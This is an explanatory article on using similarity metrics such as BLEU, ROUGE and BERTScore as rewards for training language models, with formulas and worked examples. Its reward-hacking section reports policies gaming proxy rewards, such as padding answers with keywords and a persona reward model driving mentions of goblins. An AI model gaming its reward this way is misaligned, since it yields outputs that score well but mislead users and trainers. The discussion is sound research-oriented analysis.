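# Text-similarity metrics such as BERTScore as reward signals for training language models

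## Background: replacing a learned reward with similarity to a reference answer

A similarity reward is a score that a program computes by comparing a language model's answer with a reference answer, which the trainers treat as a good answer to the same prompt. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to favour the kinds that scored well. For chatbots, the score has more often come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. Text-similarity metrics are older and need much less computation. BLEU and ROUGE count the words that two texts share, and BERTScore compares the vectors that a neural network produces for the words in each text. All three were built to evaluate finished systems, and researchers disagree about whether they can also guide training.

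*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The reference answer has a heading for each language and puts the figure at about 6.1 billion. Answer A labels its two languages and gives 6.1 billion, while answer B gives 6.955 billion. Any reader with the reference would pick A, but training requires a numeric score for each answer. BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives A 0.18 and B 0.10. Both scores are low because even a correct answer shares only part of its wording with the reference. This does little harm as long as A scores higher, since common training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the average.

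### The policy and its reward

The policy is the language model under training. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Generating text means drawing one answer from that distribution, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The result is a sampled answer, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is the number it receives. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over a collection of prompts $D$:

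$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes text generation as a series of actions, each choosing the next word, with a reward only when the text is complete. The reward function does not have to be differentiable, so it can be any program that returns a number, such as one that counts matching words. The search is difficult because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible texts of ten words, and a policy that began by choosing words at random would almost never produce one worth reinforcing.

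Training starts from a model that can already write. This may be a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pretraining), or an instruct model, which is a base model that its developer has further trained to follow instructions. The choice affects how much an experiment's result shows about the reward, because an instruct model has already learned much of what the reward is supposed to teach.

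### Where the training signal can come from

The best-known recipe for a reward model is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors took part. They wrote answers of their own for a first round of training on about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model learns to score the preferred one higher by minimising

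$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero stands for an even chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a gap of one for a chance of about 73%. Once the reward model exists, it can score any answer to any prompt without a reference. The method worked well: labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

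Preference data is also expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and buyers discard much of the early batches. The data also becomes outdated quickly, since comparisons help most when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. People pay for comparisons because judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one. For summarisation alone, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) required thousands of labeler hours, then about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. A cheaper reward would save the labeler hours but only some of the GPU time, since the policy would still have to write answers and learn from them.

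The saving shrinks further for a team that never planned to collect human data. Lambert notes that many newcomers download a ready-made reward model or get feedback from an LLM judge, a language model that they prompt to grade or compare answers. Compared with these options, a similarity metric mainly saves computation. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU could score answers up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers also use LLM judges to evaluate the trained models, so a judge's biases can affect both the training and the evaluation.

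For some tasks, a program can score answers without a judge. It can compare the final number of a maths solution with the known result, or run code against unit tests, which are small checks that the code behaves as it should. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. A sampled answer earns a fixed reward if it passes the check and zero otherwise. The method only works when there is a single result to check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the counterexample of a reply to a harmful request, which can't be judged by any one line because it should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative.

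Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does without a reward altogether. The policy sees a prompt together with its reference answer and learns to predict the reference token by token, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the reference's token at position $t$ (the prompt is left out of the notation). Stiennon and colleagues object that this loss does not separate grave errors from trivial ones. If the reference reads "approximately 6.1 billion", the probability that the policy places on "about" costs it as much as the same probability placed on a false figure one word later. Ranzato and colleagues add a problem that they call exposure bias. During training the policy always continues from the reference's words, whereas in use it continues from its own, and one odd word can lead it into a passage unlike anything it has practised.

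Training with a similarity reward combines the data of supervised fine-tuning with the procedure of reinforcement learning. The policy writes a whole answer to the prompt, and the metric then compares that answer with the reference. This removes exposure bias, because the policy is trained on its own outputs, including its mistakes. It only partly addresses the complaint about trivial errors. BLEU gives no more credit for a synonym than supervised fine-tuning does, though a different word early in an answer does not stop later words from matching. Metrics that compare embeddings, the vectors by which a network represents a token or a text, are meant to give credit for synonyms too. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), for instance, uses a sentence-level embedding model as the reward, so the policy can earn reward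 for expressing the reference's meaning in different tokens.

Chang and colleagues class BLEU as a verifiable reward because they consider it simple and transparent. But unlike a unit test, which checks that code works, BLEU only measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, and a close match doesn't guarantee a good answer.

### Three assumptions

The step from "this answer resembles the reference" to "this answer is what the user wanted" rests on a chain of assumptions:

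1. The reference answer expresses what the user wanted.
2. The metric ranks sampled answers by their closeness to the reference in the respects that matter.
3. The ranking still holds once training has pushed the policy to raise its score.

A reference answer may not match what the user wanted, whichever metric is used. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labelers, who were not the users, may have read intentions into prompts that the users did not have. Preference data has the same problem, but rewarding similarity to a reference adds a further limit, because no output can score higher than a copy of the reference. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references 61% of the time. A similarity reward would have penalized those summaries for differing from the references.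 This limit matters most for requests that have many good answers. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as what trainers use when there is no right answer, as with a poem or a tone of voice, but a similarity reward treats one text as the right answer even in those cases.

How well the metrics rank answers seems to depend on the task. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 2,500 summaries and found that it could hardly identify the ones people liked. Chang and colleagues, however, found that BLEU agreed with human choices between chatbot answers nearly as often as strong reward models did. This is probably because two chatbot answers often differ in ways that change the wording, such as a missing language or a wrong figure, while competent summaries of one article differ more subtly. In translation, quality and overlap can even move in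 opposite directions. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training on BLEURT, a neural-network metric, lowered BLEU on three of four language pairs, yet human raters found that the translations left out less of the meaning.

Agreement on a fixed set of answers cannot establish the third assumption, because training changes the answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on pairs from the stronger model trained on human feedback. A metric that can separate bad answers from fair ones may no longer be useful once most answers are fair. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports the results of training on BLEU itself. Reinforcement learning raised the English-to-French score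 from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. This is weak evidence of harm, because the raters saw only 500 sentences and the gain in BLEU was small, but Google left the step out of its experiments on production data because of it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of the third assumption in which the policy finds a way to score well without performing well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it with two functions: the true objective $r^*$, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy $\tilde r$, which training uses instead. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards answers that raise $\tilde r$ and lower $r^*$. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The two functions tend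 to rise together early in training, but later the policy reaches unusual answers, for which the proxy was never accurate.

This does not require intent. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes how, at OpenAI, a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models that OpenAI trained on it began to mention goblins. Checkable rewards have a different flaw, because a program that checks only the final number gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

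The usual defence against over-optimising the reward is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the initial model. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty. Light training against their reward model improved the summaries according to human judges, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. When the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of many sampled summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

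Similarity rewards have a safeguard that reward models lack. The reference answer gets the highest possible score, so if the reference is good, the policy cannot get the top score with nonsense. But the policy never sees the reference while it writes, and it rarely scores near the maximum. It can still learn habits that get partial credit across many prompts. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), early word-overlap rewards led models to produce text that scored well but was not fluent, and later metrics of meaning reduced this problem.

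### History

Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 and ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate translations and summaries without asking a person each time. From the mid-2010s, researchers such as Ranzato and colleagues began to train on the metrics directly, and by 2019 ROUGE was the most common reward for summarisation systems trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's work on human feedback then shifted attention to reward models. Gehrmann argues that reward models and metrics do essentially the same job, and shows that the two fields now seldom cite each other. Interest in the older approach returned in 2025 with Chang and colleagues, who credit stronger base models, better training algorithms and the supply of good reference answers written by other language models. In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues responded that BLEU misses the content people care about and proposed a different way of using references.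 In September 2026, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tested BERTScore as a training signal and found it unreliable.

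## Metrics that count shared words: BLEU, ROUGE and edit similarity

The older similarity metrics treat a text as a string of words or characters. Two words either match or they don't, and "unsafe" is as far from "dangerous" as it is from "banana". Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to combine, and the reference answer is "No, do not take these two drugs together". The policy samples two answers:

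- Answer A: "Yes, do take these two drugs together"
- Answer B: "Combining them is unsafe"

Answer A could injure the user, while answer B is correct. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the reference has eight words, A has seven and B has four.

### BLEU

BLEU is built on precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "two drugs" is a 2-gram. Plain precision is easy to inflate by repeating a common word, so BLEU clips the counts. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* gives the example of "the the the cat mat", scored against "the cat is on the mat". All five words occur in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so only two of its three uses count and the precision is 4/5. In general,

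$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{answer}}(g),\, \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the answer}}$$

where the sum runs over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the answer. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for $n$ from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)$$

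Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. The counts for answer A are:

| $n$ | n-grams in A | Also in the reference | $p_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 (all but "yes") | 6/7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 (from "take these" onwards) | 4/6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/4 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.171, and its fourth root is 0.643. The answer is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1-8/7} = 0.867$, and BLEU is $0.643 \times 0.867 = 0.56$. Answer B shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

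Google Cloud's rough guide to BLEU scores for translations does not apply to chatbot answers. In the guide, a score between 0.50 and 0.60 means very high quality, and a score of 0.18 means the gist is hard to get. But the answer about the world's population in the previous section scored 0.18 and was correct.

### Smoothing and several references

Because BLEU multiplies the four precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. This matters little in BLEU's original use, where the counts are added up over a whole test set before dividing, because some 4-gram is almost certain to match. But a reward has to score each answer separately. In an example from Google Cloud, the reference is "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The candidate "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." scores 0.27. "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on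 Mars." is about as good a paraphrase, but it scores 0 because it shares no 4-gram with the reference.

Smoothing removes these zeros. One common method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision, which changes the two Mars scores to 0.35 and 0.27. Chang and colleagues smoothed BLEU in their experiments for this reason. Without smoothing, a policy that wrote eight short answers with no matching 4-gram would get eight zeros, so the reward could not distinguish between them. But add-one smoothing also gives credit to answers with no matching words, such as answer B, which scores 0.11.

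BLEU can also use several references. Each n-gram may then match up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and $r$ becomes the length of the reference closest in length to the answer. Adding a second reference, "Combining these drugs is unsafe", raises answer B's score from 0.11 to 0.40. Answer A stays at 0.61, its smoothed score, because an extra reference never removes a match. More references therefore make BLEU more tolerant of correct paraphrases, but they do not penalise a wrong answer that stays close to one of the references.

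### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-5 count n-grams of a fixed length, while ROUGE-L, the version that matters most here, looks for the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, then

$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

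$P$ is precision, $R$ is recall (the share of the reference that the answer covers), and $F_1$ is their harmonic mean.

The longest common subsequence of answer A and the reference is "do take these two drugs together", which has six words. The missing "not" counts as one unmatched word in the reference, and the gap it leaves adds no further penalty. Precision is 6/7, or 0.86, recall is 6/8, or 0.75, and $F_1$ is 12/15, or 0.80. Answer B has no common subsequence with the reference and scores 0.

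A scores higher on ROUGE-L than on BLEU because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, whereas in BLEU every n-gram that spans the missing "not" fails to match. Allowing gaps can also inflate the score of a long answer, which may contain "the", "of" and "is" in the right order in sentences about something else.

### Edit similarity

Edit similarity measures how much of one text must change to produce the other. If the only edits allowed are inserting and deleting words, turning a text of $m$ words into one of $n$ words takes $m + n - 2L$ edits, where $L$ is the length of their longest common subsequence. Dividing by $m+n$ and subtracting from 1 gives $2L/(m+n)$, which is ROUGE-L's $F_1$. In practice the two metrics differ mostly in units, since edit similarity usually works on characters.

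Python's standard library has a close relative, `difflib.SequenceMatcher`, which SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair code, uses for its reward. It finds the longest unbroken block that the two texts share, then repeats the search in what lies to the left of that block and in what lies to the right. If the blocks contain $M$ characters in total and the two texts together contain $T$, its `ratio()` function returns

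$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

The blocks appear in the same order in both texts, so they form a common subsequence, though not always the longest one. The ratio is therefore never higher than ROUGE-L's $F_1$ computed on the same units.

In lower case and without punctuation, the reference has 39 characters and answer A has 36, counting spaces. The first matching block is " take these two drugs together", which has 30 characters including the leading space. To the left of that block, the texts also share the three characters " do". The ratio is 66/75, or 0.88, which is higher than the 0.80 for whole words because the words that differ are short. Answer B gets 0.32, mostly from chance matches such as the " the" in both "them" and "these". Unrelated English sentences rarely score near zero on characters, so low scores mean little.

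`SequenceMatcher` also has a default setting that can distort a reward. When the second text has at least 200 items, the search ignores any item that makes up more than about 1% of it. This speeds up line-by-line comparisons of long files. But in a character-by-character comparison, it excludes nearly every common letter, so the ratio of two similar paragraphs can drop sharply unless the programmer sets `autojunk=False`.

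### What the metrics reward in the drug example

Answer B is an extreme case because it shares no words with the reference. Answer C, "No, you should not combine these two drugs", is a fairer test of the metrics. It is correct and reuses five of the reference's words.

| Answer | Advice | ROUGE-L $F_1$ | BLEU | BLEU, add-one smoothing | `SequenceMatcher`, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, do take these two drugs together" | wrong | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
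| B: "Combining them is unsafe" | right | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| C: "No, you should not combine these two drugs" | right | 0.63 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The dangerous answer, A, scores highest on every metric. If these were the only three samples for the prompt, their average smoothed BLEU would be 0.35, and a method that reinforces above-average answers would push the policy towards A and away from both correct answers.

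This happens because all words have equal weight. Google Cloud notes that dropping an "a" from a translation lowers the score as much as replacing NASA with ESA, and that a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but is penalized as only one word. BERTScore would score B higher for its synonyms, but that alone does not make it sensitive to negation.

Exact matching does better when the user cares about exact form. Chang and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a verdict on some investment advice as a JSON object, a format with named fields. Two answers both called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. The JSON answer got a BLEU score of 8.7 out of 100 and the other got 2.7, since the JSON field names matched the reference. The drug example shows that a serious mistake can barely change these scores, but it doesn't show how often a policy makes such mistakes.

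### Length

How a reward treats length matters a good deal, because a policy can change the length of its output more easily than its knowledge. Precision alone favours short text. The answer "two drugs" has perfect 1-gram and 2-gram precision if the reference contains that phrase, and any further word could lower the score. Recall alone favours long text, because extra words can add matches but can't lower the score.

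BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference, but not of longer ones. Unmatched words in a longer answer still lower its score by reducing precision. For the drug question, the first four words of the reference, "no do not take", have perfect precision, but the brevity penalty multiplies the score by 0.37, so BLEU is 0.37. The full reference followed by eight unrelated words has no brevity penalty and scores 0.44. ROUGE-L's $F_1$ is 0.67 for both answers, but its recall alone would give the longer one a perfect score.

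Jiang and colleagues extracted keywords from the reference and rewarded answers that contained them, alongside a separate reward for style. In one variant, which was close to a recall-only reward, the keyword reward was the percentage of keywords that appeared in the answer. The policy learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. It averaged 17.8 over five instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method and 18.1 for training with no keyword reward at all.

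The full method instead finds the longest common subsequence of the two keyword lists and divides its length by that of the longer list. Output that repeats a keyword more often than the reference therefore scores lower. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the failure of the other variant to its ignoring keyword order, but the experiment does not separate the effect of order from that of length.

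### Tokenisation

All of these calculations depend on what counts as a word. If the comma in the drug example counts as a token, A's unsmoothed BLEU falls from 0.56 to 0.52. BLEU is also case-sensitive by default, so "Combining" at the start of a sentence does not match "combining" in the middle of one. These choices matter little within one training run, where the same program scores every answer, but they make it risky to compare BLEU scores from different papers.

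Equations and some languages cause more serious problems. "0.5", "1/2" and the typesetting code for the same fraction are equal in value but share almost no tokens. Chang and colleagues found BLEU weak on mathematics and reasoning, and suspected that both this kind of variation and their standard tokeniser, which was designed for text with spaces between words, contributed. Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a tokeniser that relies on them may treat a whole clause as one word. The clause then matches entirely or not at all, and a short answer may not contain even one 4-gram. A tokeniser made for the language, or character n-grams, avoids the spacing problem.

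### The cost of scoring

Counting words is very cheap. Chang and colleagues timed several scorers on a single example, averaging over 100 runs:

| Scorer | Seconds per example |
|---|---|
| BLEU, SacreBLEU implementation | 0.0008 |
| BLEU, Hugging Face implementation | 0.0048 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 0.0393 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 0.0732 |

The 48-fold speed-up in the previous section is for SacreBLEU relative to the smaller reward model. Chang and colleagues trained with the Hugging Face version of BLEU, which is about eight times faster than that model.

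The time saved over a whole training run is far smaller. Jiang and colleagues measured the average time per training step for a policy with 3 billion parameters on eight GPUs. A step took 131.62 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 122.38 seconds with BLEU, a saving of 7%. With random numbers as the reward, which take almost no time to produce, a step took 121.56 seconds. Nearly all of a step is therefore spent generating the sampled answers and updating the weights, and even a reward that took no time to compute would have saved less than 8%.

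The share would differ with a larger reward model or a policy that writes very short answers. Using a similarity metric also frees the GPU memory that a reward model would occupy, and a team with few GPUs may value that more than the time saved. Still, anyone who already has a suitable reward model has little reason to switch to BLEU for speed.

### Similarity rewards in commercial services

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have offered these metrics ready-made. OpenAI's *Graders* lists a text-similarity grader with a choice of BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (which also considers synonyms), GLEU (a variant of BLEU for single sentences) and a fuzzy string match. It recommends the grader for open-ended answers where experts have written reference paragraphs. The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, about a company's security policy, instead uses a language model to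 grade the one-sentence explanation and an exact string check to grade the yes-or-no verdict.

OpenAI is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI was due to shut down o4-mini, the only model the method supported, on 23 October 2026, so those customers probably have little left to train.

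Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists almost the same similarity metrics as OpenAI for use as rewards, with o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. Its advice is narrower than OpenAI's, recommending text comparison when the output must be a definite label or must resemble a known correct answer. Microsoft's schedule is also longer than OpenAI's. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers train o4-mini until at least 16 April 2027, though the base model was to retire in October 2026. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes rewards that customers of Amazon's Bedrock service write as their own code, with templates for mathematics and format checks, so a customer who wants BLEU can add it in a few lines.

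## Metrics that compare embeddings: BERTScore and sentence vectors

BERTScore replaces exact matching with a graded comparison of words in their contexts. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares the words "people like" with the reference, even though only the second means the same thing.

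### How BERTScore works

The metric relies on an encoder, a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa that reads a whole text and produces a vector for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about money and another in a sentence about a river. To score an answer against a reference, the program does the following:

1. It splits both texts into tokens with the encoder's own tokeniser.
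2. It runs each text through the encoder separately.
3. It takes the token vectors from one chosen layer of the encoder and scales them to length 1.
4. It computes the cosine of every answer token with every reference token. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
5. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text.
6. It averages the cosines of these pairs.

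If the answer's $m$ tokens have vectors $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_m$ and the reference's $n$ tokens have vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_n$, then

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$$

The dot product equals the cosine here because all the vectors have length 1. Precision measures how well the reference supports each word of the answer, and recall measures how well the answer covers each word of the reference. $F_1$ combines the two as in ROUGE-L.

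The matrix below shows the calculation for the sentence about imported cars. The cosines are illustrative and do not come from a real encoder.

| Reference ↓ / answer → | consumers | prefer | imported | cars | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| like | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| foreign | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| cars | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

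Recall is the average of the last column, 0.85. Precision averages the highest value in each answer word's column. These are the same four numbers, so $F_1$ is 0.85 too. If the answer were only "consumers prefer cars" and the other cosines stayed the same, the best match for "foreign" would be "cars", at 0.55. Recall would fall to 0.79, precision would rise to 0.87, and $F_1$ would be 0.83. Leaving out a quarter of the content lowers $F_1$ by only 0.02, because even a poor match scores more than half of the maximum.

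Zhang and colleagues recommend $F_1$ for translation. On German-to-English sentences, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. The choice of variant mattered far more for image captions. Across twelve captioning systems, the correlation with human judgement was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for $F_1$ and −0.11 for precision. But recall alone would favour long answers if used as a reward, as it does with ROUGE. When there are several references, the BERTScore program scores the answer against each and keeps the highest score.

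BERTScore takes more computation than counting words but is still fast. On a GPU from 2017, Zhang and colleagues scored a translation test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, or about 190 sentence pairs per second. BLEU took 5.4 seconds on the same test set.

### Word weights

In the basic formula, "the" counts as much as "foreign". An optional refinement weights each reference token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for rare words:

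$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{\text{number of references}}$$

Before smoothing, a word that occurs in one of a hundred references has a weight of 4.6, and a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of zero. Recall and precision both become weighted averages. If "people" and "like" had a weight of 1, "cars" 2 and "foreign" 3, the recall of "consumers prefer cars" would fall from 0.79 to 0.74, because it omits "foreign", the rarest word.

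The idf weights helped with image captions, where they raised the correlation of recall from 0.89 to 0.92, but made little difference in translation. They also make a missing "not" matter even less, because "not" is a common word, which is a drawback for advice like that in the drug example.

### Encoder, layer and input limit

Each layer of an encoder produces its own set of vectors, and the best layer for BERTScore is usually not the last. Zhang and colleagues compared the layers by how well their scores agreed with human ratings of translations, and chose layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, their default for English, and layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT model. Agreement fell sharply in the final layers, perhaps because those layers specialise in predicting hidden words, which is the encoder's training task.

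BERTScore's developers now recommend DeBERTa encoders over the default for better agreement with human scores, according to their documentation as copied on Ecosyste.ms. A newer implementation, modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, uses ModernBERT. Two experiments that both report "BERTScore" may therefore have used quite different rewards.

Encoders also limit the length of the input. BERT's limit is 512 tokens, which the reading notes in Lotso Digital Garden's *Zotero History* give as a reason not to use BERTScore on whole documents. Chatbot answers can easily exceed this limit. If the program cuts off the excess, nothing in it affects the reward, including mistakes and repetition.

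### Why raw scores are high

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores occupy a narrow band near the top. To make them readable, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences from the web, took the average score $b$ as a baseline, and rescaled:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

After rescaling, a pair that scores no better than random gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. The official program's PyPI page shows the same example texts with an $F_1$ of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after. These figures imply that two random English sentences score about 0.83 with the default encoder before rescaling. According to the release notes on PyUp, RoBERTa ranks good and bad examples correctly but gives them very similar scores. Rescaling is linear, so it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it matters when a trainer adds BERTScore to another reward or sets a threshold.

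The main reason for the high baseline is that an encoder's vectors share a common direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, called this property anisotropy and measured it as the average cosine between random words. If that average is 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 means that two words are unusually different. A simple calculation shows how the effect arises. Suppose each token's vector consists of a shared part of length 2.2 and an individual part of length 1. For two tokens whose individual parts are unrelated, the cosine is

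$$\frac{2.2^2}{2.2^2 + 1} = 0.83.$$

If the individual parts have a cosine of 0.6, the overall cosine is still 0.93, so a large difference in meaning changes the score only slightly.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosine similarity between random tokens to a few "rogue" dimensions with very large values. In layer 11 of the XLNet encoder, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and one of the 768 dimensions accounted for more than 99% of it. These dimensions also affected which words looked similar. Removing a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT changed the cosines so much that the new ones explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Standardising every dimension, so that none dominates, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. BERTScore does not standardise dimensions, but the experiments did not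 include its default encoder and layer, so any gain there is unknown.

Greedy matching raises scores further because each token gets the highest cosine in its row or column. In any two English texts of some length, full stops and words such as "the" will have close matches.

### BERTScore as a reward for summaries

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, were early to train on BERTScore. They first trained a small network to summarise news by supervised learning, then continued with reinforcement learning, using BERTScore's $F_1$ as the reward. For comparison, they trained another policy on a mixture of ROUGE-L and the supervised loss, the standard approach at the time.

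Each policy did better on the metric it was trained on. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, training on BERTScore alone gave a BERTScore of 66.9 and a ROUGE-L of 31.0, while training on the ROUGE mixture gave 61.4 and 33.1. Li and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare 500 pairs of summaries without seeing the reference. The workers judged the BERTScore policy's summary more relevant in 49% of pairs and less relevant in 39%, and rated the rest as ties. For fluency, the figures were 54% and 32%.

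Repetition explains at least part of the difference. Repeats made up 67% of the five-word runs in the ROUGE policy's summaries and 22% in the BERTScore policy's. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the filter that earlier researchers used to block repeated phrases, so the baseline was weaker than a system in ordinary use. They also found that 41% of the BERTScore policy's five-word runs did not occur in the article, up from 21%, and counted this as a gain in diversity. But new wording can be a good paraphrase or an invented fact, and they did not check the summaries for factual errors.

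In one of their examples, the reward penalized a repeated word less than a harmless extra one. In the reference headline, European finance ministers urge Swedes to "vote yes to euro". A summary ending in "vote yes to adopting euro" scored 90.4 out of 100, while one ending in "vote yes to euro euro" scored 95.1.

### Credit word by word

BERTScore's precision is an average over the answer's tokens, so each token can receive its own reward. *BERT as a Teacher* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2020) builds a reward on this idea. BLEU is hard to divide this way. A common method gives each new word the change in score it causes, but if an answer copies the reference exactly, BLEU's precision is already perfect after the first word, so that word gets all the credit and the later ones get none.

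Schmidt and Hofmann trained a policy to write sentences like those in a collection of novels, without any prompt. Every one of 500,000 training sentences therefore served as a reference. Comparing each sampled sentence with all of them would have been too slow, so the researchers grouped the BERT vectors of each word into up to 100 clusters, one for each typical use of the word. The reward for a sentence of $T$ words was

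$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{k}\, \exp\!\big(-\gamma\, \lVert \mathbf{u}_t - \mathbf{c}_{w_t,k} \rVert^2\big),$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector of the word $w_t$, $\mathbf{c}_{w_t,k}$ is the centre of that word's $k$-th cluster, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the credit falls with distance. Each term belongs to one word. The credit still depends on context, since BERT's vectors do: replacing one random word noticeably changed the vectors of about seven words around it.

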